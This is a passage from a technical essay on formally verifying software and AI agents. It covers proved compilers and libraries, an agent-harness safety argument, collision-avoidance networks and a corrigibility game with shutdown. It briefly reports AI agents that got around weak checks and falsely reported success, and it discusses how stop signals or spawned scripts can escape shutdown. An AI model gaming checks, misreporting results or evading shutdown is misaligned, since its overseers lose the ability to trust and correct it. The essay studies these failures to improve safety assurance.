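Kobeissi built these examples himself, and they do not show that deployed code contains the same faults. Two of the five also failed full verification for an unrelated reason. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) adds that for simple arithmetic and loops with a fixed range, hax "verifies what it claims to verify."

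The ability to insert assumptions may matter more now that AI writes proofs. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software and prove properties of it. The prover confirmed 49,280 separate conditions, but some defects showed up only in tests, attempts to communicate with other software, or human review of the specifications. Where the checks were weak, the agents tried to get around them and reported success.

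### A proved compression library

The developers of Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, report that a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the result correct. One of the main theorems is that for any data $x$ below a size limit, compressing and then decompressing it gives back the original:

$$D(C(x)) = x.$$

This is a strong result about the pair of functions, but it applies only to compressed files that $C$ produced, and an attacker can write a different file.

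kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing would not assume the code was sound and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, making more than 105 million runs. It found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime sets aside $24 + n$ bytes. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which return to zero after $2^{64} - 1$. For the largest possible $n$,

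$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}},$$

so the runtime reserves 23 bytes, and the program can then write far more than that into them. A ZIP file of 156 bytes is enough to trigger the overflow if its header claims the maximum size.

The other bug was in the part of the library that reads ZIP files, about which no one had proved anything. If a header gives a file's size as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the library tries to allocate that much memory and crashes. In both cases the library passes on a number from an untrusted file without comparing it with the file's actual length. That comparison would have stopped both attacks on this library, but the overflow would have remained in Lean for other programs to trigger.

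The fuzzers found no memory errors in the library's own code. The proofs are probably only part of the reason, because the ZIP reader had no memory errors of its own either, although it had no proofs. Lean's design rules out most such errors in ordinary code.

Even the proof checker can have bugs. Lean (2026) fixed one in July that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as proven, including false ones.

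### Where proofs held

The evidence for verification is at least as good. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues severely tested CompCert, the verified C compiler that the seL4 team tried. They generated random C programs with their tool, Csmith, compiled each one with several compilers, and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

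Researchers tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, of which Fonseca and colleagues count 11 in CompCert. They found none in CompCert's verified optimisation passes after searching for about six years of processor time, but found bugs in the corresponding part of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's bugs were mostly in its unverified front end, which reads the C code. A few came from its model of a processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on one field of an instruction.

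Some evidence also comes from deliberate attacks. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to protect military vehicles against hacking. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. On the helicopter's mission computer, they used seL4 to isolate untrusted software, such as the camera's, from the functions needed for flight.

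In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the separation held and they could not affect the flight's safety. A trial like this covers only the attacks that people thought to try, but it tested the outcome that the operators cared about, on a real machine running a great deal of unverified software.

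Another approach is to extend the proof to more of the system. In *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021), Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues at MIT built a light that people can switch on and off over a network. They proved a single theorem covering the application, the network driver, the compiler and the processor design. It guarantees that the signals the processor exchanges with its devices follow the specification, whatever packets arrive.

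The instruction set shows why a single theorem helps. A compiler's proof normally assumes a description of what each processor instruction does, and if that description is wrong, the proof no longer guarantees that compiled programs run correctly. The researchers proved that their processor satisfies the same description their compiler relies on. Nobody has to trust the description, because an error in it would make one of the two proofs fail. The theorem still leaves some parts uncovered, including the tools that turn the processor design into hardware, the network chip, and the specification of what the light should do.

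For some years the method seemed limited to tiny systems like this one, until AI made much larger proofs practical in 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of Signal's main software library in its compiled form, so neither a compiler nor a translator like hax has to be trusted. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and Lean checked them. People still have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the proofs rest on, which is about three times the length of seL4's C code.

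Proofs at this scale can also be narrow, because a program proved not to crash can still return the wrong answer. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show only that programs exit without crashing when they start from one of 239 entry points, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled RISC-V processor running a model of Linux.

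### Did the researchers find bugs where they looked?

Across these cases, proof removed the kinds of bugs it addressed, and most of the remaining bugs were at the boundary of the verified code. Some of this pattern is a selection effect, because Kobeissi's audit method begins by listing the code that a project has excluded from its proofs, and nine of the thirteen vulnerabilities he found were there. His count therefore doesn't measure how much more likely a bug is in unverified code than in verified code.

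The other studies are less open to this objection. Fonseca and colleagues deliberately examined the boundary, but they also searched the protocols for months. Csmith's random programs went through the whole of each compiler, and the agent that tested the compression library had no information about which parts had proofs. Both found their bugs outside the proved code. The compiler study seems the strongest evidence because it tested for wrong answers as well as crashes and had other compilers for comparison.

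The successes in this record are harder to apply to agents. Verdi's developers had proved the complicated part of their system, and the unproved code around it was short enough to test thoroughly. If a guarantee covered only an agent's model, the whole harness would be unproved, and the harness performs many of the tasks that failed in these systems, such as splitting text into commands, passing on numbers from untrusted files and recovering after a crash.

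## The argument from a safe model to a safe agent

In the scratch folder example, Ana could lose a file through a link, an unquoted path, a shortened summary, a substitute model or a second tool. Each of these involves a different piece of software. Writing the agent as a loop of separate functions helps show what someone must check before relying on a guarantee about the model.

### The loop as five functions

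Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, describe an agent as a model, a harness and an environment. Their harness does several jobs that can fail separately, so it is useful to give each job its own function. Let $w_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$, including a record of what the agent has done so far. Let $m_t$ be the harness's memory, which holds the conversation, any summaries and any stored notes. One step is then

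$$p_t = \mathrm{enc}(w_t, m_t), \qquad y_t \sim M(p_t), \qquad c_t = \mathrm{dec}(y_t),$$

$$(w_{t+1}, r_t) = \mathrm{exec}(c_t, w_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = \mathrm{upd}(m_t, y_t, r_t).$$

The encoder builds the prompt $p_t$, a program samples the output $y_t$ from the model's distribution $M(p_t)$, and the decoder extracts the tool call $c_t$, if there is one. The executor runs the call and returns a result $r_t$, which the memory update stores along with the output.

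*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) defines a tool more simply, as a function from one string to another. This suits the paper's aim of proving that a given output came from a given agent. But the definition has no variable for the disk, so it doesn't distinguish a tool that deletes a file and replies "done" from one that only replies "done". A safety argument has to include the parts of the world that the executor changes.

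### Six premises

Suppose researchers have proved that for every prompt $p$ in a set $D$, every output that $M$ can give is in a set $\Phi(p)$ of acceptable outputs. In Ana's case, $D$ contains the prompts that state her rule about the scratch folder, and $\Phi(p)$ excludes any output with a delete call that names a path outside that folder.

Let $S$ be the set of worlds in which the agent has destroyed none of Ana's other files. Let $K$ be the set of memory states that still contain her rule and an accurate record of the work. The argument from the model to the agent needs six premises.

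1. Identity: the model that replies is the one the researchers analysed, with the same weights and settings.
2. Coverage: whenever $w_t \in S$ and $m_t \in K$, the prompt is in $D$, and what it says about the world is true and stays true until the call runs.
3. Translation: if the prompt is true and the output is in $\Phi(p_t)$, the decoder and executor produce only effects that Ana permits.
4. Memory: if $m_t \in K$ and the output is in $\Phi(p_t)$, then $m_{t+1} \in K$.
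5. Mediation: the agent changes the world only through the executor, which runs only calls that the decoder found in the model's outputs.
6. Accumulation: if $w_t \in S$ and the agent's effects at step $t$ are ones that Ana permits, then $w_{t+1} \in S$.

Suppose also that the agent starts with $w_0 \in S$ and $m_0 \in K$. Take any step that begins with the world in $S$ and the memory in $K$. By coverage, the prompt is in $D$. By identity, the guarantee applies to the model that replies, so the output is in $\Phi(p_t)$. By translation, Ana permits the resulting effects, and by mediation, the agent has no other effects. By accumulation, $w_{t+1}$ is in $S$, and by the memory premise, $m_{t+1}$ is in $K$. The next step therefore also begins with the world in $S$ and the memory in $K$, so by induction the world stays in $S$ however long the task runs.

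The premises are sufficient for the agent to be safe, but not all of them are necessary. An agent whose only tool reads the weather forecast cannot delete Ana's files, whichever model replies and whatever the summary leaves out. So if a premise is false, the agent may still be safe, but we can't conclude that it is from the guarantee about the model.

Some of the premises can be met partly by keeping records. For example, Gertler and colleagues want every harness specification to state the version and configuration of the model it goes with. Other premises require more than they seem to.

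### Prompts that are true and stay true

Coverage requires a true prompt as well as one in $D$, and Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, show why. Defamatory text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a reader can judge it from the text alone. The call `delete_user(7731)` is different. It is fine if an administrator wants the account gone, and harmful if the instruction came from a stranger's web page. Li and Zhao write the condition for staying within bounds as

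$$\mathrm{auth}(a) \subseteq A,$$

where $\mathrm{auth}(a)$ is the authority that the action $a$ exercises and $A$ is the authority that the user granted. Neither $A$ nor the source of the instruction appears in the output, so no test of the output alone can decide whether an action is harmful.

They also conclude that training cannot make actions safe, because the model never receives this information. That seems too strong, since Ana's prompt states what she has permitted and $\Phi(p)$ can depend on the prompt. But the model receives only the encoder's version of what she permitted. If the encoder leaves out her rule, or presents a stranger's text as hers, a model that follows its prompt perfectly can still delete the wrong file.

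A prompt can also become false after the encoder has built it. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives a small example. Two processes find the greatest common divisor of $a$ and $b$ by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. One process changes only $a$, and the other only $b$. In a more detailed version, the first process copies $b$ into a private variable and then subtracts the copy from $a$. If $b$ changes in between, the process subtracts an out-of-date number, which the original could never do. The detailed version is correct only if $b$ stays the same while $a$ is larger, and the other process happens to ensure this.

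An agent takes a similar risk when it lists a folder and deletes a file by name several seconds later. If Ana has saved something new under that name in the meantime, the deletion is a mistake even though the listing was correct. In the example, the second process automatically prevents this kind of error, but no other part of the agent's system does, so the harness has to lock the file or check it again before deleting it.

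### What a call means

Translation connects two different kinds of thing, text and changes in the world. Researchers who study compilers have a similar problem, because a compiled program can do things that have no equivalent in the source language, such as running out of memory. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*, deal with this through a relation $s \sim t$ between source traces and target traces, where a trace is the sequence of events in one run. If $\pi_T$ is the set of target traces that someone is willing to accept, the source program has to stay within

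$$\tilde\sigma(\pi_T) = \{\, s \mid \text{every } t \text{ with } s \sim t \text{ is in } \pi_T \,\}.$$

For Ana, $s$ is a sequence of calls in the model's outputs and $t$ is a sequence of changes on her disk. The set $\tilde\sigma(\pi_T)$ contains only the sequences of calls whose possible effects are all harmless. If the scratch folder may contain links, this set excludes some deletions that the guarantee about the model allows, so that guarantee is weaker than Ana needs. Researchers could try to prove a stronger property of the model, but it would probably be easier to change the wrapper so that a call has fewer possible effects.

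The choice of relation matters because some relations make every compiler count as correct. Abate and colleagues point out that this happens if $\sim$ relates every source trace to every target trace. It also happens, less obviously, if $\sim$ relates whatever a program does to whatever its compiled version does. A developer can make the same mistake by documenting a delete tool as doing whatever its code does now. The tool then always matches its documentation, even if it follows links out of the folder.

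### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose Ana lets the agent move files anywhere, since moving a file doesn't destroy it, and lets it delete anything in the scratch folder. The agent moves her tax return into the scratch folder and then deletes it. She permitted both steps, but she has lost the tax return.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the general form of this problem. A forbidden capability $f$ may require two others, $u_1$ and $u_2$, at the same time. An agent with only one of them cannot reach $f$, but an agent with $u_1$ and an agent with $u_2$ can reach it together. A single agent can also reach $f$ in two steps, if it gains one capability in the first step and still has it when it gains the other in the second.

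Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. Of 900 task runs from two public benchmarks for agents with several tools, 42.6 per cent contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. Joint requirements are therefore common, but most may be harmless, so the figure does not measure how often they are dangerous.

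The standard way to solve Ana's problem in a proof by induction is to prove something stronger. If $S$ also requires that the scratch folder contain only files she put there, moving the tax return into it takes the world out of $S$, so she can no longer permit that move. Such combinations are hard to notice beforehand. Changes to a harness can combine in the same way even if developers have checked each one, and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) finds that existing research mostly considers one component at a time.

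### When the model and the memory depend on each other

The model gets a good prompt only if the memory is intact. But the memory consists largely of the model's earlier outputs, so it stays intact only if those outputs were acceptable. Each side meets its specification provided the other does, so the reasoning looks circular.

Assume-guarantee reasoning handles such cases by proving a property of the whole from parts that each satisfy their guarantee if the others satisfy theirs. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, developed an early version for processes that communicate only through messages. Jonsson and Tsay, in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, explain how it avoids circularity. Each component must satisfy its guarantee up to the current state, provided that its surroundings have satisfied the assumption up to the *preceding*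 state. Both guarantees hold at the start, and if both have held up to step $t$, each component's assumption is met, so its guarantee also holds at step $t+1$. No guarantee ever depends on itself at the same step. The induction about Ana's agent works this way because the memory at one step depends on outputs from earlier steps.

The specification has to include the delay by requiring the guarantee to remain true for at least one step longer than the assumption. Abadi and Lamport used the wording "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds" in an earlier paper, but later found it too weak and added this requirement. The earlier wording allows a component to break its guarantee first if its surroundings break the assumption afterwards. For example, a model could emit a forbidden deletion at step 5 and still meet its specification because a faulty compaction damaged the memory at step 9.

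The weaker form is still in use. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent meets its contract if every run either satisfies the guarantee or violates the assumption. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Under this definition, an agent that refunds too much in the morning still meets its contract if the policy service fails in the afternoon. A monitor that checks each call as it happens can avoid this problem because it records which failure came first.

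The parts must also control different things. In *A Logical View of Composition*, Abadi and Plotkin call the reasoning "obviously (and intriguingly) circular", and prove that it is sound for a large class of properties if each guarantee restricts only its own component. An agent meets this condition if only the harness can write to its notes. If the model can also edit them through a shell, the harness alone cannot guarantee that they stay intact. The reasoning also fails if, for example, both guarantees are the same statement, because "the notes file stays intact if the notes file stays intact" is true of any program, including one that erases the file.

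### Why the induction does not cover every property

Abadi and Lamport show the limits of the method with two variables, $c$ and $d$, that both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies $d$ into $c$, and the other copies $c$ into $d$. The first process guarantees that $c$ is always 0 if $d$ is always 0, and the second guarantees that $d$ is always 0 if $c$ is. Both variables stay at 0, because whichever process changed its variable first would have broken its guarantee while the other was still keeping its own.

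If "is always 0" becomes "is eventually 1", each process still meets its specification, because it would copy a 1 if the other process's variable ever became 1. But both variables stay at 0 forever. The induction fails because there is no first moment at which either process does something wrong. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission".

A safety property, in the technical sense, is one that a system can violate only at some particular moment, such as "the agent never deletes a file before Ana approves." A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, such as "the agent eventually tells Ana about a problem." Suppose the model reports a problem only after the notes show that someone has reviewed it, and the harness marks the problem as reviewed only after the model has reported it. Both parts follow their rules, but each waits for the other, so Ana never gets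 a report.

There are other ways to prove liveness. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) uses techniques similar to those for proving that a program terminates. *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan) gives a special rule for circular cases. However, *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier) proves that rules of this kind must either allow some false conclusions or miss some true ones.

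The argument is no longer circular if the guarantee for one side doesn't depend on the other. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' stored memory, has machine-checked theorems about the memory's integrity that hold whatever strategy the model follows. The theorems still depend on the harness; for example, they assume that it labels each item by its source and that nothing can alter a stored block.

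### A harness that turns refusals into deletions

Even if a model is guaranteed to refuse every harmful request, its harness still needs to be checked. An otherwise normal harness could have one decoder rule that turns every refusal into a call to delete Ana's documents. Ana would then lose her files whenever the model correctly refused a request, and more reliable refusals would make that loss more likely.

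A different model would not solve the problem, because for any model and any effect that the executor can produce, someone can write a decoder that ignores the model's output and always requests that effect. So no guarantee about effects can hold in every harness. But a guarantee about the output text can hold in every harness if it covers every possible prompt, because even the refusal-inverting harness does not control the model's reply.

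A developer could build a milder version of this harness by accident. For example, a decoder that searches the output for commands might find one in the sentence "I will not run `rm -r ~/Documents`". Some operators are also dishonest. Grigor and colleagues report that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, so their method is designed for cases where the agent's host may replace the model or alter its inputs and outputs. The method lets an outsider check that an output came from the declared agent, which supports the identity premise, but it assumes that the model service and the tools behave as specified.

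Researchers in secure compilation study a more general question, which is what remains true of a program after someone links it with arbitrary code. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, write $P$ for the program, $C$ for the code around it (its context) and $C[P]$ for the two together. $P$ robustly satisfies a property $\pi$ if

$$\text{for every } C \text{ and every trace } t \text{ that } C[P] \text{ can produce}, \quad t \in \pi.$$

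Robust property preservation means that a compiled program robustly satisfies every property that its source program robustly satisfies. Ordinary compilers do not ensure this. For example, a cryptographic library may have a proof that its interface never leaks a server's private key, but if someone links the library into an application with a memory bug, an attacker can read the key directly from memory.

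If $P$ is the model and $C$ is the harness, the refusal-inverting harness is a context that causes the harmful event by itself. Abate and colleagues describe two ways to deal with such contexts. One is to restrict the context so that it cannot cause such events. The other is to record whether the program or the context caused each event, and to hold the program responsible only for the events it caused. The second gives a weaker result, because it shows only that the context cannot make the program take a dangerous action, and the context may still take that action itself. Restricting the harness would protect Ana's files. A record of what caused each event would only show her afterwards that the model had not requested the deletion, though this would help someone find the bug.

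### How failure rates add up

Since current models don't come with exact guarantees, it is worth seeing what happens with failure rates. Suppose, for illustration, that the model emits an unacceptable output once in 10,000 calls and that a task takes 1,000 calls. If failures are independent and any one of them causes harm, the agent completes the task safely with probability

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905.$$

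Now suppose that the interface, meaning everything between the output text and its effect, also fails once in 1,000 calls. The probability falls to

$$(0.9999 \times 0.999)^{1000} \approx 0.333.$$

| Model failures | Interface failures | Probability of a safe task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | none | 0.905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.333 |
| none | 1 in 1,000 | 0.368 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.819 |

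Replacing the model with a perfect one raises the probability from 0.333 to only 0.368, while making the interface ten times more reliable raises it to 0.819. The calculation assumes that neither part stops the other's errors. If the wrapper instead blocks forbidden calls, an unacceptable output causes harm only when the wrapper fails on the same call.

Independence is a doubtful assumption. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, point out that each step of an agent depends on what came before. They give bounds for three layers of checks that don't need independence. For two parts, where $p_M$ is the probability that the model gets through the whole task without a failure and $p_I$ is the same for the interface, the corresponding limits are

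$$\max(0,\; p_M + p_I - 1) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{safe}) \;\le\; \min(p_M, p_I).$$

If the two probabilities are 0.905 and 0.368, the combined probability is between 0.273 and 0.368. Bensalem and colleagues say that strengthening one layer cannot compensate for a gap in another. They are right in that the whole can't be safer than its weakest part, but a better model does raise the lower limit.

These limits still use the figure of 0.368, which assumes that the interface's failures are independent from one call to the next. Without that assumption, a rate of one failure in 1,000 calls could leave no task safe, if every task contains exactly one failure, or 999 tasks in every 1,000 safe, if one task fails at every call and the others never fail. Software bugs often cluster as in the second case. The wrapper that leaves paths unquoted fails whenever a path contains a space and works otherwise, so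 Ana can't infer much about her own computer from an average over many users.

The chain rule of probability gives an exact formula without assuming independence. Bensalem and colleagues apply it to successive layers of checks, but it works for successive steps too:

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \Pr(\text{step } t \text{ is safe} \mid \text{all earlier steps were safe}).$$

This is the induction in probabilistic form. If each step has at most a 0.0011 chance of failing, given that all earlier steps were safe, then a 1,000-step task has at least about a 0.333 chance of being safe, whether or not the steps are independent. To use this result, testers need to measure failures in agents already hundreds of steps into a task, with the long prompts and summarised histories built up by then, because the failure rate on fresh, short prompts could be much lower.

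## Two proved decision rules placed in a larger system

Researchers have proved exact results about two kinds of decision rule, but nobody has an exact guarantee for a current language model. The first rule is a set of small neural networks that choose which way a drone should turn when another aircraft comes near. The second is an idealised assistant that asks a human before it acts. The proofs cover only what each rule chooses.

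### Single turns

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it gives the aircraft one of five advisories: clear of conflict (carry on), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong one at 3 degrees per second. An early version looked up the best advisory in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is too large for much aircraft hardware. Its developers then trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table in under three megabytes.

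Each network takes in the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. That network gives each advisory a score, and the advisory with the lowest score is selected.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of these networks. Each network has 300 internal units that compute $\max(0, x)$, so each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Fixing which of the two every unit does makes the whole network a linear function, which is easy to analyse, but there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex leaves units undecided for as long as it can while it looks for a counterexample, so it examines only a tiny fraction of the combinations. Its proofs are exact except for rounding errors.

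Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Two require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the intruder directly ahead, and they proved both for all 42 networks they checked. Another requires a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, and they proved it for the one network it concerns. They also found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table. Checking a property about distant, slow intruders took about four and a half days of computing and still ran out of time on four networks. The same ten properties remain a standard benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues now allow verifiers 116 seconds for each combination of network and property.

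Katz and colleagues noted at the end of their paper that someone still had to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reported that such a proof was still missing.

### Whole encounters

Bak and Tran (2022) set out to supply it in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They combined the networks with equations for the motion of both aircraft and assumed conditions that favour the system: perfect sensors, a drone that obeys instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

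They worked backwards from every possible near collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. For each one, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and kept only the positions from which a network would have given the advisory that led there. They repeated this until no positions were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before running the networks. They then replayed any near collision they found on the original system, without rounding. It usually took less than a minute to find one that also occurred in the original system.

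In one of these encounters, the drone is flying at 114 feet per second (78 miles an hour) and the intruder approaches from behind at about 1,100 feet per second (750 miles an hour). Based on the positions and headings that Bak and Tran give, the intruder would have crossed behind the drone and passed about 4,250 feet to its right if the drone had not turned. But when the intruder is about ten miles away, the network advises a weak right turn. It repeats this advice for 47 seconds, then advises a mix of weak and strong right turns. These turns bring the aircraft within 254 feet of each other, which counts as a collision.

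The two properties proved for 42 networks don't rule this out, because they cover an intruder directly ahead and this one was miles behind. Proving more properties of the same kind might not have helped. In another encounter, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range and keeps the drone turning for almost a minute, until the aircraft are 309 feet apart. A property such as "the drone always turns when an intruder is in range" would have held throughout. Whether a turn is enough depends on how fast the aircraft are moving and how much time is left, and neither the network nor a proof about its output includes the equations of motion needed to work that out.

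Each advisory also changes the next input. In a third, 159-second encounter, the system has been turning the drone left. A few seconds before the collision, the direction to the intruder passes through "directly behind", where its numerical value jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, and the advisory switches to a strong right. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause. Turning either left or right might avoid an aircraft directly behind, but switching direction partway through the turn might not.

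The networks were early prototypes, and the collisions mostly involve a slow drone and a very fast intruder. When Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, an average of only 17 ended in a collision. They also proved the system safe when the drone flies at 1,000 feet per second or more, but only for the version with rounded inputs. The system still failed under assumptions that should have made collisions easier to avoid.

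*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had already verified two simplified systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, together with the aircraft's motion. According to Bak and Tran, the horizontal proof covers a single fixed speed for each aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a system that stores selected entries from the table and runs a network only when no stored entry applies. This corrects the network where it departs from the table, but the safety of an encounter then depends on whether the table's own advisories avoid collisions.

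### An assistant that asks first

An agent is corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct it and shut it down. In the game Nayebi analyses, the assistant's total score is a weighted sum of five separate utilities, $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, listed in decreasing order of weight.

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for a human's approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting down unasked.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
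3. Truthfulness: +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty of up to 1 for changing which other goals remain achievable.
5. Task: how useful the outcome is, between $-B$ and $B$.

The weights must also be far enough apart. The main condition is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

If $B = 1$ and the caution penalty is always 0 or 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. If an assistant waits but also lies, incurs the full caution penalty and fails at its task, it scores $7 - 4 - 3 - 1 = -1$. If it acts without asking but is otherwise perfect, it scores $-7 + 4 + 1 = -2$. So waiting is always better, and similar comparisons show that the best policy is also truthful and cautious.

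The theorem assumes that waiting is possible and that the assistant maximises exactly this sum. It assumes nothing about how wisely the human answers. An earlier result about corrigible assistants was less robust. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows that it can fail if the game has more than one round, the human is not fully rational or giving feedback reduces the payoff.

Nayebi extends the theorem to many rounds and to assistants that learn the utilities imperfectly. Later rounds count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ per round, so a late mistake costs the assistant little and a nearly optimal one may make it. For $T$ rounds, the bound on the probability of failure therefore contains the factor

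$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{-t}.$$

The proof also needs safety margins that limit $\gamma$. When the caution penalty is 0 or 1, Nayebi gives $\gamma < 1/3$ as sufficient, but this limit seems too high. The smallest margin is at most $\alpha_4$, and it must exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times a sum of weights that is always more than $4.5\,\alpha_4$, which requires $\gamma < 0.1$. With $\gamma$ this small, each extra round makes the bound at least ten times larger. Nayebi suggests limiting reward size to allow a larger $\gamma$, but the bound still grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For a task with hundreds of tool calls, it is of little use unless the errors are almost zero.

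### When the stop signal goes missing

Suppose Ana's agent contains a perfect maximiser of this kind, which asks her before every deletion. In the game, she replies ON or OFF, and OFF leads straight to a permanent shutdown state without any action by the assistant. The theorem establishes that the assistant will ask, but the shutdown itself is built into the rules of the game. On Ana's computer, the harness has to shut the assistant down when she replies OFF.

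A harness might lose Ana's "no" and, after a minute without an answer, treat the request as approved. The assistant has waited, told the truth and deferred to her, but the file is gone. Nayebi proves that something like this is possible, using an example in which the overseer always replies ON. The assistant meets every condition for corrigibility in a single round, yet the outcome is worse than shutdown. A further result shows that the human benefits on average, but it assumes that the overseer replies OFF whenever acting is expected to be worse than stopping. Even if Ana does this, the replies that reach the assistant through this harness don't meet that assumption.

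The switch-access utility does not help, because Nayebi defines the shutdown states to include every state that follows an OFF reply. By that definition every switch works, so the penalty is always zero. A developer could define shutdown independently, for instance as "no process of the agent is running". Even then, the penalty is for *changing* whether the switch works, so a switch that was broken from the start would incur no penalty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that under the original, broader account of corrigibility, agents should also repair broken shutdown buttons. Nayebi's list of conditions does not include this requirement.

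A delay is less serious if the harness holds the action until Ana answers, because the assistant keeps waiting. It matters more if she approves an action and then changes her mind. In the game, an action happens within one round and she cannot interrupt it. Deleting a large folder, however, can take minutes, and her stop request might sit in a queue until the deletion finishes.

Rewording is a problem if the harness passes her reply to the model as text. A summary might change "Stop everything" to "the user would like fewer deletions". The game has no such step, so the theorem doesn't cover how the model interprets the message. It would be safer for the harness to act on the stop request directly.

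The theorem partly covers processes that the agent launches. The many-round game has an action for starting a sub-agent, which inherits the same five utilities, and the definition of corrigibility requires every sub-agent to accept shutdown. But a shell command can also start a script that empties a folder every hour, and a script cannot inherit utilities. Although OFF ends everything in the game, on a real computer the script may keep running after the harness exits, unless the harness tracks and ends it.

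Nayebi also acknowledges that current measures of truthfulness and side effects work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, that extending them to agents that use tools for hours will need richer data, and that open-ended actions such as writing code are still a matter of research. Nayebi proves that if an attacker may have altered the agent, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will ever violate corrigibility, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. To measure deference, Nayebi proposes using the probability that the model assigns to a stop token. This would measure the model's output, but not whether anything actually stops.

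The theorem is still useful, because a harness can reliably stop a program that doesn't resist, while one that looks for ways around the switch is much harder to stop.

### Properties that last for a whole task

Some properties of single decisions do guarantee safety over a whole sequence. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, studied a neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. Let $c$ be the current level, $f(c)$ the dose the network chooses, and $C(f(c), t)$ the amount that this dose adds after time $t$. They proved that whenever $c \le C_{\text{safe}}$,

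$$c + C(f(c), t) \le C_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

If the limit is 20 and the level is 12, for example, the next dose may add at most 8. The level is then still within the limit when the following dose is due, so the same property applies again, and by induction the level never exceeds the limit. The rule "no dose adds more than 8" is also a property of single doses, but three such doses could bring the level to 24 if the body cleared little in between. The induction proof assumes a simplified model of the body and doses far enough apart for each to reach its peak before the next.

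A property like this is called an inductive invariant because it holds at the start and still holds after any step the rule can take from a state where it holds. If the invariant also excludes every unsafe state, it supplies the sixth premise of the argument from model to agent, that permitted steps don't add up to harm. The requirement itself is often not an invariant. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) gives the example of an aircraft that is just far enough from its leader but closing too fast to avoid a collision. The aircraft meets the distance requirement now but will soon violate it whatever the pilot does, so the invariant has to include speed.

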